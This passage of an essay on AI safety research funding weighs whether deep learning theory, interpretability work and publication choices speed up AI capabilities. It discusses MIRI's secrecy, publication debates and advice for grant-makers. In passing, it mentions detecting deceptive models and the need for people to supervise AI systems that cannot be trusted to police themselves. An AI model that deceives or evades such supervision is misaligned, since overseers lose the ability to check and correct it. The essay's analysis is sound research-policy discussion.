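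MIRI accepted that its secrecy policy would make it harder to work with people elsewhere. It also noted that the risk matters less if powerful AI is close, because a deep theoretical idea would have little time to influence how companies build it. MIRI has since made policy and communication its main focus. Outsiders cannot tell whether its secrecy delayed any advance in AI, because they don't know what it kept secret.

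#### The interpretability debate

Researchers had a similar argument about interpretability a few years later. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* recommends showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. It also warns that a few decisions will account for most of the effect, so a record of harmless papers is no reason to be less careful with the next one. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, wanted a large community that shared its findings internally and promised not to use them for capabilities. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* went further and concluded that most good interpretability research shouldn't be published.

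People on the other side thought this misunderstood how interpretability improves. They argued that a small group could work in private without losing much if progress depended on one insight, but that secrecy would be ruinous if it depended on thousands of people using software, complaining about it and fixing it. One participant would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

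Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought publication rules mattered less than the choice of question. In his view, a researcher whose finding would do harm if published could probably have worked on something better. Casper said much the same. This seems right for most grants, although it doesn't help a researcher who accidentally finds a dangerous result while studying something harmless.

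#### What secrecy would have done in these cases

There are reasons both to keep physics-style theory private and to publish it. A formula is easy to copy, so one paper can reveal the whole result. But outsiders have repeatedly found mistakes in published work. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the Chinchilla constants, and Kosson and colleagues found that μP seems to work for a different reason from the one originally given. If a funder had kept these results private, the errors would probably have gone uncorrected.

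Withholding μP would also have had only a modest benefit. Laboratories could have replaced most of it with experiments, so secrecy might have delayed them by a few weeks. Withholding a theory of scaling exponents could delay capabilities for much longer if no laboratory found it independently, so a delay in publishing that sort of result would be worth debating.

### When proofs become cheap

A safety researcher argued in 2026 that AI systems would be close to superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, and that their mathematical ability was growing faster than their ability to do AI research. If so, people could for a while improve their methods for verifying models faster than companies improved the models. The researcher added that guarantees are most valuable if alignment turns out to be hard, and that proofs that are easy to produce would make those guarantees achievable. The researcher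 therefore recommended spending heavily on tools for turning safety questions into precise mathematical statements.

The main objection is that proofs aren't the bottleneck, because most of the work is usually in turning a scientific problem into a well-defined mathematical one. Nobody has a general method for doing that. The critic who raised this objection also knew of basically no well-defined problem whose solution would help much with the dangers of advanced AI. Another commenter thought alignment needs better concepts more than it needs proofs.

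Defenders reply that making proofs easier to produce would help with concepts too, because a theorist who can quickly work out the consequences of a definition can discard bad definitions sooner. They concede that some questions, such as whether different people's values would converge, are still too vague for this to help, but think that the question of how to break a neural network down into circuits may be close to precise enough.

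Physics-style theory includes problems at both ends of this range. The Alignment Research Center asks for algorithms that estimate a random network's average output more accurately than sampling does. A computer can score every attempt, so an AI system might do well at this. There is no such score for finding out whether a model is deceptive. Unfortunately, many capability questions are easy to score, because anyone can check a predicted learning rate or scaling exponent by training a model. Unless theorists first make more safety questions precise, AI systems that do mathematics could easily help capabilities more than safety.

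#### The answer from theorists

Simon and colleagues give three reasons for people to do this work now, even if AI systems will soon do it. They say that theory is already useful and will become more so. They doubt that an AI system working alone will suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. They also argue that people will have to supervise AI systems unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can understand would help them supervise.

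The first answer won't reassure anyone worried about spillover, because most current uses make training more efficient. The second is a forecast that may prove wrong, because AI is improving quickly at mathematics. The third is the best argument that the theory helps safety, but it applies only to theories about things a supervisor needs to know. It also doesn't cover the Alignment Research Center's work, because the center expects its explanations to be too large for people to read.

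#### Would automated research shorten the path to capability?

AI systems that do research could also turn published theory into better training methods much sooner. An automated researcher could read a theorem, write the code and test it on small models within a day. Finding out whether the idea still works in a large model would be the slow part. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho reports that people at frontier laboratories describe this problem, and he quotes one who said that many ideas "look good at small scale" and then disappoint. Ho thinks the need for large experiments will probably prevent a runaway acceleration, but he is far from certain.

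If the need for large experiments is what holds automated researchers back, theories that predict the results of those experiments from small ones are more dangerous than they look today, because they remove part of the obstacle. μP does a little of this for hyperparameters, and a theory of scaling exponents would do much more. Estimates of how often a finished model fails wouldn't help in the same way.

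Faster progress would also shorten the head start that each method gives. If effective compute grew 1,000x a year, a method that halved the compute needed would put developers at most five weeks ahead. But safety researchers could lose those weeks at a time when they had very few to spare.

### What a funder can do

The choice of question is the easiest thing for a funder to control. Funders can imagine that a project succeeds completely and ask who would most want the answer. If it would be a pretraining team, the applicant needs a specific safety use that outweighs the benefit to training. "Finding out whether small models can predict how often large ones agree with a mistaken user" is specific enough, unlike "understanding deep learning".

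The grant should also name the quantity that the theory will predict. Everybody already measures average loss and benchmark scores, so they are convenient to study, but companies can also use the results at once. Better targets for a safety grant include the probability of a rare output, a model's estimate of a hidden variable, and which of two rules a model learns when both fit the training data. A funder may have to pay someone to develop a way of measuring such a quantity before any theorist can predict it.

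Simon and colleagues warn that theorists often feel pressure to add an engineering benefit to a scientific paper, and that doing so usually weakens the science and rarely changes practice. Safety funders can remove some of this pressure by saying in advance that they give no credit for faster training. This requires no extra funding and might prevent a few unnecessary demonstrations of how to use a result to improve capabilities.

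Publishing openly is a sensible default, because outside critics have found so many errors and companies could have found most of the savings themselves. Any exception should be narrow and agreed before the work begins. If a result would clearly improve large training runs and engineers could use it immediately, the grantee could first show it to two or three outside reviewers and wait for a fixed period before publishing. The grant terms should specify who decides and when the delay ends, because a researcher with an exciting result is badly placed to make those decisions impartially.

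Funders can ask grantees for better evidence than a story about future benefits:

- a prediction written down before the experiment, including the result that would count against the theory
- a comparison with the simplest alternative, such as a text classifier or a fitted formula, with equal effort spent on tuning both
- any compute savings measured at two or more model sizes, counting the compute used to find the method
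- a test of whether acting on the theory changes the behaviour in a retrained model, where that is affordable
- a list of where former students and staff now work, and on what

It would be unreasonable to expect a small theory group to produce all of this for a first grant. But after several years of safety funding, a group should be able to name at least one behaviour that it can predict better than someone could by running the model and counting how often it occurs.
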